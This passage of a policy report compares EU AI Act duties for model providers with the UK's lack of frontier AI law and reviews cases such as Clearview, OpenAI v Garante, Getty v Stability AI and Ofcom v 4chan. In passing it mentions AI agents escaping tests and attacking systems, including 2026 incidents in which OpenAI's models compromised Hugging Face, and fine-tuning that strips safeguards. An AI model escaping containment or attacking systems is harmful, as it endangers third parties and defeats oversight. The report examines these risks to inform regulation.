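Suppose an insurance software company in Turin adapts an American model to handle Italian claims. The American developer trained the model with 6 × 10^24 operations, too few for the law to presume systemic risk. The Turin company would take on a model provider's duties if its own training used more than a third of that, or 2 × 10^24 operations. The model has 70 billion parameters, and engineers often estimate that training takes about six operations per parameter per token (a word or part of a word). Training on a billion tokens of claims files would therefore take 6 × 70 billion × 1 billion operations, or about 4 × 10^20. That is roughly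 one five-thousandth of the limit, so the company has no duties as a model provider.

The Turin company then trains the American model on 100 billion tokens of legal and medical text, using about 4 × 10^22 operations, which is still only 2% of the limit. But if the American developer has kept its training computation secret and the Turin company cannot estimate it, a fallback limit applies, as Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains. For models without systemic risk, that limit is a third of 10^23 operations, or about 3.3 × 10^22, so the company would become a provider. It would have to document its changes, have a copyright policy and publish a training summary, but only for the computation and data it added, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*.

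The fallback limit for models with systemic risk is a hundred times higher. The Turin company could therefore do the same training on a more powerful and potentially more dangerous model and have no duties. If it passed that limit, it would take on all the safety duties for the modified model.

The amount of extra training is a poor guide to the extra danger, because a little fine-tuning can remove a model's safeguards. Since the one-third rule is only an indication, the Commission could still argue that such a change significantly affects systemic risk and makes the company that made it a provider. Otherwise the original developer remains responsible, and the Code requires signatories to make their safeguards robust against fine-tuning attacks.

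### Signing the Code, or not

The Code's drafters stated explicitly that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act. Providers can use the Code to demonstrate compliance until European standards bodies publish a harmonised standard, a technical standard that the EU formally recognises. Only a harmonised standard creates a legal presumption that a company meets the duties the standard covers. The Commission has accepted the Code as an adequate way to demonstrate compliance, but can still find that a signatory broke the Act.

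According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, signatories have less administrative work and more legal certainty. The Commission knows what documents to expect from them and when.

A provider that does not sign the Code of Practice has the same duties under the Act. It must show the Commission that it meets them by "alternative adequate means", which probably involves much of the same work: risk assessments, test results, a procedure for incidents, and an explanation of why these are good enough. Such companies may face closer scrutiny, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2025), a law firm's blog. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it must prove in its own way that it meets the rules on transparency and copyright.

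The Code may also influence companies that refuse to sign. A non-signatory that reported a cyberattack after eight days could argue that this was not an undue delay, but the Commission would probably compare that with the five days signatories have. A signatory that took eight days would have broken its commitment and would find it harder to argue that it had complied with the Act. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggested in July 2025 that the safety chapter could shape expectations of frontier developers worldwide.

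### Older models and the 2026 Omnibus

The Act gives developers until 2 August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the EU market before 2 August 2025. The Code also lets a company use an older model as a safe reference point if it launched the model before the Code came out in July 2025, knows it well and has no reason to think it too risky. The company can then skip outside evaluation of a new model that scores no higher on relevant tests and creates no materially different risks. Frontier developers can seldom do this for their flagship models, which usually score higher than earlier ones, but it could help them with smaller and cheaper versions.

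The Digital Omnibus of July 2026 mostly changed other parts of the Act. It postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems until 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses such as recruitment and law enforcement, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. It also gave developers of generative AI systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to add machine-readable marks to their output. WSGR, an American law firm, pointed out in August 2026 that the Omnibus did not change when enforcement against model providers starts.

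The Commission had proposed the delay because standards were not ready and some member states had been slow to appoint authorities to enforce the rules. In the draft it sent to the European Parliament and Council in November 2025, it estimated that all the changes together could save between €297 million and €433 million.

The Omnibus did not change the duties for model providers. The Commission's online copy of the Act marks the amended passages, and none are in Articles 51, 52 or 53. Lawmakers gave more time to companies that sell recruitment software and medical devices, many of them European, but kept the timetable for the mainly American companies that build frontier models. This may have reflected practical problems more than priorities, because model providers already had a Code to follow and a single supervisor.

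### How much depends on the developer's word

Much of the AI Office's information comes from the companies it supervises. A developer estimates its own computation, sets its own risk limits, chooses its outside evaluators and writes the report on its own model. A company could therefore understate its computation or choose easy tests and still appear to comply. Computation is the weakest point because outsiders can only estimate it, and a developer that reported 9 × 10^24 operations instead of 1.1 × 10^25 would avoid the presumption of systemic risk.

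The Commission does not have to accept what companies tell it. A company whose model is above the threshold must prove that it qualifies for an exemption. If a provider fails to declare a model, the Commission can designate the model and fine the provider. The AI Office can also ask signatories for more test samples, and outside evaluators can tell the Office directly what access they had. The Office's formal powers include examining a model itself.

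In a recent FAQ, the Commission's AI Office called "technical compliance dialogues" its preferred first step in enforcement, WSGR reported, with formal powers available if the dialogues fail. The dialogues are better suited to honest mistakes and unclear rules than to concealment. A developer that lied about its computation would be more likely to get caught through its own employees, who can report violations using the Commission's secure whistleblower tool.

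## What UK law requires, and the frontier AI bill that has not come

UK law has no equivalent of the duties that Articles 53 and 55 of the EU's AI Act place on model providers. A company can train a frontier model in Britain, or sell one there, without notifying anyone, writing a safety framework or hiring outside evaluators. If the model causes serious harm, the company has to report it only if some other law requires it. Foreign AI companies must still obey British laws on matters such as personal data and illegal content, but Parliament wrote most of these with other businesses in mind.

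### The 2023 principles

In its March 2023 white paper, the UK government asked existing regulators to apply five principles to AI in their own fields: safety, security and robustness; transparency and explainability; fairness; accountability and governance; and a way for people to contest decisions and get redress. The Financial Conduct Authority would apply them to banks, for example, and the medicines regulator to diagnostic software.

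The principles have no legal force. The Conservative ministers who published them chose not to put them in a statute, saying that rigid rules could hold back innovation. They expected to later give regulators a legal duty to have due regard to the principles, but no government has done so. Regulators can use the principles when deciding how to apply the laws they already enforce, but they cannot fine a company for ignoring them.

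Suppose a British bank uses an American model to assess loan applications, and the model turns down women more often than men with similar finances. The Equality Act and the financial rules apply to the bank. The principles give no regulator the right to see the developer's tests for bias or its tests of whether the model can help someone make a biological weapon.

Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer who has proposed his own AI bill, criticised this arrangement in Computer Weekly's *The upcoming King's Speech* (2026). He argued that the regulators know their own fields but not AI, and that some sectors have no regulator. Three regulators had just told Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights that the technology was moving faster than they could. One of them, the Equality and Human Rights Commission, had been on a frozen budget for more than a decade.

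### Existing laws that reach companies abroad

Several British laws apply to foreign companies, and each has its own test for which ones it covers. The table also includes a cyber security bill that Parliament had not passed as of early December 2026.

| Law | When it covers a company abroad | What it touches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online Safety Act 2023 | Its service has "links with the United Kingdom": a significant number of UK users, the UK as a target market, or a material risk of significant harm to people there | Web search, content that users share, pornography | How a developer trains and tests a model |
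| UK GDPR, Article 3 | It handles personal data as part of the activities of a UK establishment, or handles data about people in the UK to offer them goods or services or to monitor their behaviour there | Personal data in training sets and conversations | Dangerous abilities learned from other data |
| Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 | Broadly, it copies works in the UK | Training on British servers | Training abroad |
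| Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | It runs a data centre in the UK or supplies managed IT services there | Security of those facilities and services | How a developer tests and releases a model |

ChatGPT easily has enough British users to meet the Online Safety Act's test, but the Act mainly covers search services and services on which users share content with each other. Ofcom, which enforces the Act, told companies in November 2024 that a chatbot able to search several websites or databases counts as a search service. That left out chatbots that talk privately with one person and do not search. In February 2026 ministers announced that they would bring all chatbots under the Act's rules on illegal content. Even then, the rules would concern what a chatbot shows its users, so a developer could obey them all without testing whether its model could hack into a network.

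The UK GDPR, the version of EU data protection law that Britain kept after Brexit, covers foreign companies that offer services to people in Britain or monitor their behaviour. An American developer that offers them a chatbot, free or paid, must therefore handle their conversations lawfully. It is less clear whether the law covers a developer that bars British users but trains on British people's social media posts, because collecting text for training is not obviously monitoring. British tribunals have considered the limits of that term in a dispute with the American facial recognition company Clearview AI.

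Of existing UK laws, data protection law comes closest to regulating model development, because it can govern how a company gathers training data. But it applies only to personal data, so the Information Commissioner would have no say over a model learning how to make a toxin from chemistry papers that contain hardly any.

Copyright law is weaker against foreign developers. UK law does not require developers to have a copyright policy, as the AI Act does. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records that in July 2026 a peer asked why ministers had not committed to making commercial developers disclose their training data. The minister conceded that the government's earlier copyright proposals had won over neither the creative industries nor the technology companies.

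The government introduced the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill in November 2025. Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 14th May 2026* shows that the Commons resumed work on it in the session that began that month. 10 Downing Street promised on 1 December to pass it. The Bill would require the companies it covers to report serious attacks within 24 hours. If an American developer's AI agent escaped from a test in California and attacked a British hospital, the hospital might have to report the attack, but the developer would not, unless it also ran a service that the Bill covers.

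Prosecutors would have trouble with the same case. The Computer Misuse Act 1990 can apply to someone abroad who breaks into a computer in the UK, but the basic offence requires the person to know that the access is unauthorised. A company whose agent got out by mistake would probably lack that knowledge.

### AISI's position in law

Ministers set up the AI Security Institute (AISI) as a team inside a government department, with no statute behind it. Burnham could therefore move it to the Cabinet Office without asking Parliament, and a later prime minister could close it the same way. It cannot demand documents, enter a company's premises, delay a launch or fine anyone. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes it as a research body set up to give governments "a scientific understanding of the risks".

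When a peer raised this lack of powers in the July exchange, the minister replied that the government relies on the institute's advice and will legislate where it needs to.

### The promised bill

Labour's manifesto for the 2024 election promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". The King's Speech that July, which set out the new government's plans for the parliamentary session, was more cautious, promising only that ministers would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation". Hansen, in *Burnham, neoliberalism and AI*, quotes the manifesto pledge and urges the Prime Minister to return to it.

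According to Lord Holmes, the government said it would have a draft bill ready at the end of 2024, and later announced a consultation for autumn 2025. Neither had appeared by March 2026. Press reports in early 2025 attributed the delay to a wish to stay aligned with the new Trump administration. A few months later the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, was planning a broader bill that would also cover copyright, tying frontier safety to a dispute where the government had pleased nobody. When an MP asked for a timetable in January 2026, Kanishka Narayan answered that the government does not speculate about legislation for future sessions, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

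The new parliamentary session opened in May 2026 without an AI bill. Hansen thinks ministers had abandoned the manifesto pledge in favour of a bill meant to make regulation support economic growth. The government was still promoting that bill in the Lords in July, the month Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as Prime Minister. Capacity's *Andy Burnham becomes UK Prime Minister* (2026) reported that the science and technology department, which had been responsible for the promised AI bill, had merged into the business department.

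Another King's Speech is not expected before late 2027, according to a law firm's article on Mondaq, a legal commentary website. But ministers can introduce a bill at any point in a session if they find the parliamentary time.

Parliament's committees pressed ministers on AI regulation after the summer's testing incidents, in which OpenAI's models compromised the AI company Hugging Face. In a letter published by UK Parliament, one committee asked ministers whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient and what rules there were for reporting such incidents. Nation.Cymru's *Burnham urged to back international call for tougher AI rules* reported that the Commons business committee had invited Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to a hearing on 13 October to ask them whether the law should require independent tests before a model's release.

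The Joint Committee on Human Rights went furthest, recommending on 14 September a dedicated AI Act and a statutory body that could test systems before they go on sale and withdraw risky ones. AISI has never had such powers. Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor (2026), in *AI & Human Rights*, doubted that a single body could know enough about every sector, from healthcare to legal services. This is a fair objection to one regulator for all uses of AI, but it has less force against a regulator for a few frontier developers, whose models are the same whichever sector uses them.

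### The superintelligence bill

On 8 September, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to ban artificial superintelligence. He used the Ten Minute Rule, which allows a backbencher to make a short speech in favour of a new law. The campaign group ControlAI drafted the bill. More than 70 MPs and peers, 15 of them former ministers, then signed a letter asking Burnham to support the bill, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026).

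The *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, ControlAI's own draft, defines a superintelligent system as one that could seriously damage national security because it can defeat or get around the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. A company can calculate before training whether a model will pass the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations, but not whether it will meet this definition. The draft therefore also covers what it calls precursors, which include computing power and skills such as carrying out cyberattacks or manipulating people without meaningful human direction.

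People who intentionally or recklessly develop a superintelligent system could go to prison for life. Companies could be fined £18 million or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater, and a court would have to order the forfeiture of the model's weights. A company with annual turnover of £36.5 billion could be fined up to £3.65 billion, plus £5 million for each day the offence continued.

The draft would also ban work on automated AI research, in which AI systems choose and carry out much of the research without a person approving each main stage. OpenAI has publicly said it aims to build an automated researcher. A laboratory in Britain with the same goal would have to give it up, even if its current models were far from superintelligent.

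The government said the bill was not the right approach. Figueiredo (2026) reported in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that ministers were "exploring" narrower measures against national security risks.

The bill's second reading, normally the first debate on a bill's principles, was due on 13 November. UK Parliament's *What's on* (2026) lists it twelfth among 28 private members' bills for that day. The Commons stops debating such bills at 2.30 p.m. and usually gets through only the first few, so Sobel's bill had almost no chance of a debate. MPs can approve a bill without debate at the end of the day, but a single objection blocks it, and government whips routinely object to bills that ministers oppose. The bill therefore had no realistic way forward without the government's support, which had already been refused.

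MPs have set aside 13 Fridays for private members' bills in this session, the last on 19 March 2027, according to Parallel Parliament's *Monday 8th June 2026*. Sobel can ask for another date, but bills that have already made progress get priority on the later Fridays.

### Emergency shutdown powers

Sobel and members of the Lords have also tried to add a "kill switch" to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Sobel's version would let a minister order UK data centres to shut down as a last resort in an AI emergency, according to ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*. The peers' version could also allow ministers to shut down AI systems themselves and close premises where there was a catastrophic risk to critical infrastructure, national security or human life, according to Mondaq (2026).

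The government rejected the idea. The Cabinet Office told the BBC that the UK cannot "simply turn AI off", because blocking access would not stop people from developing or misusing AI elsewhere. This argument is about AI abroad, so it is a weaker reason to refuse a power to shut down a rogue agent running on UK servers, where an order might contain the damage even if other copies survived overseas. Ministers could still object that a mistaken order might cut off hospitals and banks that use the same data centre.

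### Burnham's statement and the Manchester Compact

When Burnham took office in July, AI seemed to the Financial Times a largely peripheral concern of his, according to The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*. In September he told the UN General Assembly that the UK should be an "honest broker" for a single set of global principles. Hughes's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments* reports that officials had also told AI companies they expected full visibility of new models, and had threatened to legislate for transparency.

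On 30 November, Burnham told a committee of senior MPs that AI was at a tipping point. This came a few days after a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions that he said AI tools had enabled. He asked AISI to publish a letter that had briefed him on the risks. According to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards*, the institute was "highly uncertain" about the pace of progress but warned that on the current path AI's capabilities could grow faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. The warning does not recommend a statute or any other particular remedy.

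Burnham proposed an international agreement, the Manchester Compact, with four "guardrails":

- People can tell when AI is going wrong and can step in.
- Developers tell governments and the public about risks, and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

Much of this is already in EU law or the EU's Code of Practice, at least for models with systemic risk. Burnham is asking the G20, which includes the United States and China, for commitments that Britain has not made compulsory for companies in London.

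The UK wants leaders to agree the Compact at the G20 summit in Manchester on 27 and 28 November 2027. AISI is to publish proposed technical standards before the group's next meeting, in Miami. The G20 works by consensus. Hours before Burnham's speech at the UN, Donald Trump told the UN that the United States "totally rejects" what he called a globalist scheme to control AI. A compact that Trump could sign would probably have to leave out enforcement. Britain could have joined countries closer to its position, but in September it did not sign a declaration, led by Finland and Norway, calling for mandatory testing before release. More than 20 countries supported it, including Germany, Canada and Ireland.

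No AI bill accompanied the statement. The only legislation promised in Downing Street's written account was the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The account also promised a Cabinet committee on AI and a share of £500 million in new money for AI testing and cyber defence. Burnham has acknowledged that the existing approach may not always be sufficient, the Cyprus Mail reported. But he indicated to the MPs that agreement on international principles should come before a British bill. If Britain follows that order and agreement comes only in November 2027, a frontier AI law is unlikely before 2028.

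### Voluntary testing or a statute

Ministers argue that the risks of AI depend on how people use it. The minister told the Lords in July that a system that helps teachers raises different problems from one that discovers drugs, so regulators who know each field should write the rules. The government told IBTimes UK that regulating by use also leaves companies free to innovate. This approach works well for a biased recruitment tool, but it does not deal with the testing incidents of 2026, which happened before anyone had used the agents in any sector.

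The government's better argument is that cooperation gets officials into the laboratories. AISI has a budget about eight times that of its American counterpart, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). Companies can benefit from its testers, while a badly written statute could put lawyers in charge of a technical exchange. The arrangement also depends on Washington. Darren Jones, a former Cabinet minister, thinks Britain's special access to American models is part of the reason the government wants to stay in step with the United States. He nonetheless wants mandatory testing and thinks Britain could broker it with the Americans.

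Critics say that a voluntary arrangement can fail when the public needs testing most, which is when a company would prefer to avoid it. Anthropic's decision not to give AISI Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, mentioned in the Mondaq overview, showed that a developer can decline. A statute would attach consequences to a refusal, though it would not make the testers more skilled. Lord Holmes also cites polling by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, in which 89% of respondents supported an independent regulator. That shows public backing for a regulator in general, not for any particular duties on frontier developers.

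In a Lords debate in May 2024 on the AI bill he had proposed, Holmes warned that if Britain did not legislate, businesses "looking for a life raft" would align with the EU AI Act, according to Parallel Parliament's *Third Reading* (2024). This is at least plausible for frontier developers, since a company that has written a safety framework for the EU has little reason to write a different one for Britain. But British officials have no right to see that framework, so AISI has to ask for it, whereas the AI Office can require a company that signed the Code to provide it unredacted. A short British law could narrow that gap by requiring developers to give AISI the same documents, which would be little extra work because they have already written them.

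Ministers and supporters of a statute disagree mainly about how companies would respond if testing became compulsory. Ministers fear that Britain would lose models or access to them, while supporters expect companies to comply, as they mostly do with other British laws. Requiring developers to share existing documents would be a less burdensome way to find out than a licensing system or a ban.

### What London could demand of Google DeepMind

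British law already gives officials some powers over Google DeepMind that they lack over a company with no presence in the UK. DeepMind's London office counts as a UK establishment, so data protection law covers personal data handled as part of the office's activities, even if the servers are in the United States. The Information Commissioner can get a warrant to search the office. A Commons committee can formally summon anyone in the UK, but not an executive in San Francisco, and it has little power to punish those who refuse. A 2021 law also lets ministers block the sale of a British AI company on national security grounds, but Google had already bought DeepMind in 2014.

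None of these powers concerns the safety of a model. Parliament could pass a law that does. It could require a laboratory in London to notify officials before a large training run, admit inspectors, let AISI test its models and stop work that officials considered too dangerous. It could also make directors and staff in Britain criminally liable, as ControlAI's draft would. That draft aims to prevent superintelligence from being developed "within the United Kingdom", so it would affect DeepMind most, while a laboratory in California doing the same work would mostly escape it.

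Parliament could pass a law that applied to a Californian laboratory, but British inspectors could not enter its premises without American consent, and American courts generally refuse to enforce other countries' fines. The UK's main leverage would be access to its market. It could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, as the EU does with its own duties. OpenAI and Anthropic also have offices in London, so the UK could take action against their staff and property there, though they have much less of both in Britain than DeepMind does.

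Britain's power to enforce its rules would be limited even in London. Google may train Gemini in data centres abroad and keep the weights there, in which case enforcing an order to the London office would depend on its American parent's cooperation. Google could also move sensitive work to California. That would be difficult, since many of the people who do the work live in Britain and might not want to leave, but a law that applied only to laboratories on British soil would give the company a reason to try. A condition on sales would avoid this problem because it would apply equally to models from London and San Francisco.

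For now the government treats Google DeepMind and Anthropic much alike. When Burnham pressed the heads of both companies in November about what their research was showing, no law on frontier models required either of them to answer.

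## How older EU and UK laws have been applied to foreign AI firms

As far as is publicly known, no court has yet ruled on the AI Act's duties for model providers. The Commission has not fined any provider under the Act. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *Advocate General gives opinion on AI chatbots using online news articles*, the first generative AI case to reach the EU's Court of Justice is a copyright dispute between a Hungarian publisher and Google, which the Court has yet to decide.

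For several years, judges have heard disputes with technology companies under older laws on data protection, copyright and online safety. Several companies argued that the wrong law was being applied or that the wrong regulator was handling their case. The results depended on where the affected people lived, where the company did its copying, whether it had a European office and whether it owned assets that officials could seize.

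### Clearview AI and people in the UK

Clearview AI, an American company, copies people's photographs from websites and social media into a database that its customers use for facial recognition. In May 2022 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces UK data protection law, fined it £7.5 million for collecting pictures of UK residents and issued an enforcement notice. Clearview has no office in Britain, and it sold its service to police forces and government agencies in other countries.

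Clearview appealed, arguing first that the ICO had no jurisdiction. The First-tier Tribunal, which hears appeals against the ICO, agreed in October 2023, according to *Upper Tribunal hands down Clearview v ICO judgment* by the barristers' chambers 11KBW. The tribunal accepted that Clearview's activities fell within the territorial scope of data protection law because they affected people in the UK. But it thought that work for foreign governments was outside the law's material scope, meaning the kinds of activity the law covers.

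In October 2025 the Upper Tribunal overturned that decision. It held that Clearview's use of the photographs related to monitoring the behaviour of UK residents, and that having foreign police forces as customers did not exempt the company, according to the ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025). A company can therefore be subject to UK law even if its customers do the monitoring. The law firm Stephenson Harwood (2025) noted that the ruling also matters to overseas companies that enable their customers to process data.

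The Clearview ruling does not settle whether the law covers a developer that bars British users but trains on their social media posts. Clearview built its database so customers could identify particular people, while a language model developer usually has no interest in any one person. The ICO would have a stronger case if the developer sold a tool for building profiles of individuals.

The case is unfinished. The Upper Tribunal sent it back to the lower tribunal to decide whether Clearview broke the law, then on 19 December 2025 gave the company permission to go to the Court of Appeal on jurisdiction. When Ashfords' *The extra-territorial reach of the UK GDPR* (2026) reviewed the dispute in March 2026, nearly four years after the fine, that appeal had not been heard and no tribunal had decided whether the fine was justified.

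### OpenAI, Italy and the move to Ireland

OpenAI challenged a European fine on different grounds, arguing that the Italian data protection authority, the Garante, was the wrong regulator. The outcome depended on the order of events.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI launches ChatGPT |
| 20 March 2023 | Some users can see the titles of other users' conversations in a data breach |
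| 24 March 2023 | OpenAI sets up an Irish subsidiary |
| 30 March 2023 | The Garante temporarily bans OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy |
| 11 April 2023 | The Garante suspends the ban and orders changes |
| 26 January 2024 | The Garante notifies OpenAI of formal proceedings |
| 15 February 2024 | The Irish authority formally recognises the subsidiary as OpenAI's EU establishment |
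| 2 November 2024 | The Garante fines OpenAI €15 million and orders a six-month public information campaign |
| 18 March 2026 | A court in Rome annuls the Garante's decision |

The dispute was about the one-stop shop, the EU's rule for data protection cases that cross borders. If a company has an establishment in the EU, the authority in the country of its main or only establishment leads, and the other national authorities act through it. A company with no EU establishment has no lead authority, so each country's authority can act against it within that country.

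The Garante accepted that the Irish authority had taken the lead on 15 February 2024. It sent that authority its files on continuing infringements but kept those on infringements it considered complete before that date. These infringements included failing to report the data breach and failing to identify a legal basis before starting to train on personal data.

Judge Damiana Colla of the Tribunale di Roma (2026) rejected that division, relying on a 2019 opinion by the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national authorities. In the Board's view, if a company sets up in the EU while a case is pending, the case passes to the new lead authority unless the first authority has already made a final decision. The Garante had decided almost nine months too late. Colla also objected that if finished and continuing infringements went to different authorities, a court would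 have to examine the merits of a case to determine which authority had the power to bring it.

Colla started from the position that EU data protection law covers foreign companies that offer services to people in the EU, whether or not they charge. She did not consider OpenAI's nine other grounds of appeal, including its objections to how the Garante had applied EU law to it from the launch of ChatGPT. The judgment therefore does not support the idea that a company without a European office is free of EU data protection law.

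The practical result still favoured OpenAI. The Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) described the Garante's decision as the only final one in Europe on generative AI under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. The law firm ADVANT Nctm thought the Garante's procedural defeat was in practice a defeat on the merits (*Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order*, 2026). No appeal by the Garante appears to have been reported.

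Critics argue that companies can use the one-stop shop to pick their regulator, and PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* treats the Rome ruling as proof of a structural weakness. The rule has a sensible purpose, since a company could otherwise face 27 different decisions about one product. But it can also benefit a company that sets up in the EU late. OpenAI launched ChatGPT without an EU establishment and gained a single lead authority before any other authority had finished its investigation.

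The Garante's emergency ban had more effect than its fine. The threat to its service seems to have made OpenAI act faster than a penalty it could challenge for years. OpenAI supplied information and offered to cooperate, and the Garante suspended the ban after 12 days. The company never had to pay the €15 million fine, because the court suspended it in 2025 in return for a guarantee and then cancelled the guarantee. Colla noted that any national authority can still take provisional measures in urgent cases, even when another authority has the lead.

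OpenAI's argument would not help a model provider under the AI Act, which has a single supervisor for models.

### Where the copying takes place

In copyright cases, where a model was trained can matter more than where its developer is based. Getty Images, an American photo agency, sued Stability AI in the High Court in London, claiming that it had copied millions of photographs to train its image generator, Stable Diffusion. Stability AI is based in London, so Getty had no difficulty suing it there. But by trial Getty conceded that it had no evidence of any training in the UK and withdrew its claim about training, according to Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd (High Court)*. It also dropped its claims about the images that Stable Diffusion produced.

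The judge, Joanna Smith, did not want anyone to think she had cleared Stability AI of Getty's claims about AI training. In a later High Court judgment on the order, *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd*, she asked for wording to record that Getty had "fought all the way to closing submissions and then abandoned" them. English law on AI training is therefore as uncertain as it was before the trial.

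Getty kept one copyright claim that could have applied to training abroad. UK law forbids importing an article that the importer knows, or has reason to believe, is an infringing copy. Getty argued that Stable Diffusion's weights were such an article because making them in the UK would have infringed copyright (Adde, 2026, *Getty Images v Stability AI*). Smith rejected this argument on 4 November 2025, holding that a model that does not store the photographs is not a copy of them.

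Smith let Getty appeal, and told the parties that the point had "potentially far-reaching ramifications" for AI models and software, according to Tobitt (2025). Hogan Lovells's case tracker lists the appeal as pending. If Getty wins, a developer could infringe British copyright by importing a model that it had trained lawfully elsewhere. This would most affect downloadable models, because a company that keeps its weights on American servers and sells access over the internet could argue that it had imported nothing.

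A week after Smith's judgment, a Munich court reached a very different result in a case about song lyrics. GEMA, the German society that collects royalties for composers and lyricists, sued both OpenAI's American company and its Irish subsidiary, as set out in Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI*. It argued that ChatGPT could reproduce large parts of protected lyrics on request. The court found infringement in both the model and its answers, according to TechnoLlama's *Victory for GEMA in Germany against OpenAI*, a blog post that calls parts of the reasoning unconvincing. The court ordered OpenAI to stop the infringement and disclose information, and left the amount of damages for later.

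The London and Munich rulings differ partly because the facts did. Smith concluded that Stable Diffusion did not contain Getty's photographs, while GEMA could point to recognisable lyrics in ChatGPT's answers. Answers are also easier to tie to a country than training is. If someone in Germany asks for a song's lyrics and receives them, a German court has a local event to consider, wherever OpenAI trained the model.

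OpenAI appealed in early December 2025, according to the Swiss law firm MME (2026), which thinks the case could eventually reach the Court of Justice. Hogan Lovells lists it as pending in the Munich Higher Regional Court. GEMA is also suing Suno, which makes an AI music generator, in the lower court. GEMA wants licence fees for training, for reproduction in the output and for what users do with that output, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory (2026).

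The dispute that has reached the Court of Justice also concerns a chatbot's answers. Like Company, which runs websites in Hungary, sued Google in Budapest, claiming that Google had trained Gemini on its articles and that the chatbot had repeatedly copied them for users in 2023 and 2024. The defendant is Google Ireland, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Lawsuit on unauthorised use of press publications in AI chatbot outputs*. The Hungarian court referred four questions, two about training and two about answers, but none about whether it has jurisdiction over Google.

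The Court's Grand Chamber of fifteen judges heard the case on 10 March 2026. On 3 November Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the Court, gave an opinion that helped both sides. He thought a chatbot's provider may infringe a publisher's rights if the chatbot gets around a paywall to retrieve an article, or if its answer reuses the article's wording so closely that the reader no longer needs the original. In his view, the provider is responsible if such use is part of its business model or if it has not taken credible and effective measures to prevent it. He did not consider reporting an article's facts to be an infringement.

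Szpunar advised the Court not to answer the question about training, because there was no evidence that Google had used Like Company's articles to train Gemini. He added that EU law generally permits training on protected works unless the rightsholders have opted out. Google welcomed that part of the opinion, according to *Setback for Google as EU court adviser warns AI chatbot may breach* (Landauro and Foo, 2026).

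The Court usually follows its advisers but does not have to. Landauro and Foo expected a ruling in the coming months. If the Court agrees with Szpunar, its ruling will not settle whether a publisher's opt-out binds a company that trains its models in the United States. A developer could still contest the AI Act's copyright duty on that point, but it would have to change how its chatbot presents European news.

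### Ofcom and 4chan

Unlike these companies, the American message board 4chan denied that a European or British judgment would matter to it. 4chan is not an AI company, but its dispute with Ofcom over the Online Safety Act is the clearest test so far of whether Britain can collect a penalty from a firm with no presence in the country.

Ofcom claimed authority over 4chan because of the site's British audience. 4chan had told advertisers that it had more than 20 million visitors a month and that over 7% of its users, or about 1.4 million people, were in the UK, its second-largest market (Reason's *4chan & Kiwi Farms Can't Sue U.K. Internet Regulator in American Court*, 2026). In April 2025 Ofcom demanded the assessment of illegal content that the Act requires, and 4chan did not provide it. Ofcom fined the site £20,000 that October, plus daily penalties that came to £6,000 in total. In March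 2026 Ofcom fined it another £520,000, mostly for the lack of age checks on pornography. 4chan's lawyer, Preston Byrne, mocked the new fine in his reply (City AM's *4Chan ridicules Ofcom after UK regulator issues £500K fine*).

4chan and another forum, Kiwi Farms, sued Ofcom in Washington, arguing that its demands violated their constitutional rights. Judge Rudolph Contreras dismissed the suit on 15 September 2026. American law generally protects foreign governments and their agencies from lawsuits, with an exception for commercial activity, and Contreras held that Ofcom's actions were regulatory, not commercial. He said the forums were using the courts "as a sword against Ofcom" rather than to defend themselves, according to The Straits Times' *US court dismisses 4chan's case against Britain's media regulator*.

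Contreras did not decide whether Ofcom was within its rights, although Ofcom presented the dismissal as confirmation that it was. Curcio (2026) points out in *4chan, Kiwi Farms Lose U.S. Fight to Block UK Online Safety Act* that he left open whether the demands violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech and whether Ofcom could enforce its fines in the United States.

Contreras's remarks on enforcement were discouraging for Ofcom. Since 4chan has no property abroad, Ofcom would probably have to ask an American court to make it pay. Contreras observed that American courts generally refuse to enforce foreign judgments that violate the US Constitution, and cited a 1995 case in which a court rejected a British judgment on those grounds. He added that they do not have to enforce foreign penalties even when there is no constitutional problem. *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in the 4chan Case*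 (Byrne, 2026) treats these remarks as settling the matter. They carry weight but do not bind another judge, and Byrne is 4chan's own lawyer.

International agreements give Ofcom little help in collecting fines abroad. The law firm Katten notes in *A Byrne Storm Is Brewing* that Ofcom could sue in England and seize a company's British assets, or ask a foreign court to recognise the debt under a 2019 convention on judgments. But the convention excludes administrative matters, which probably include a regulator's fines.

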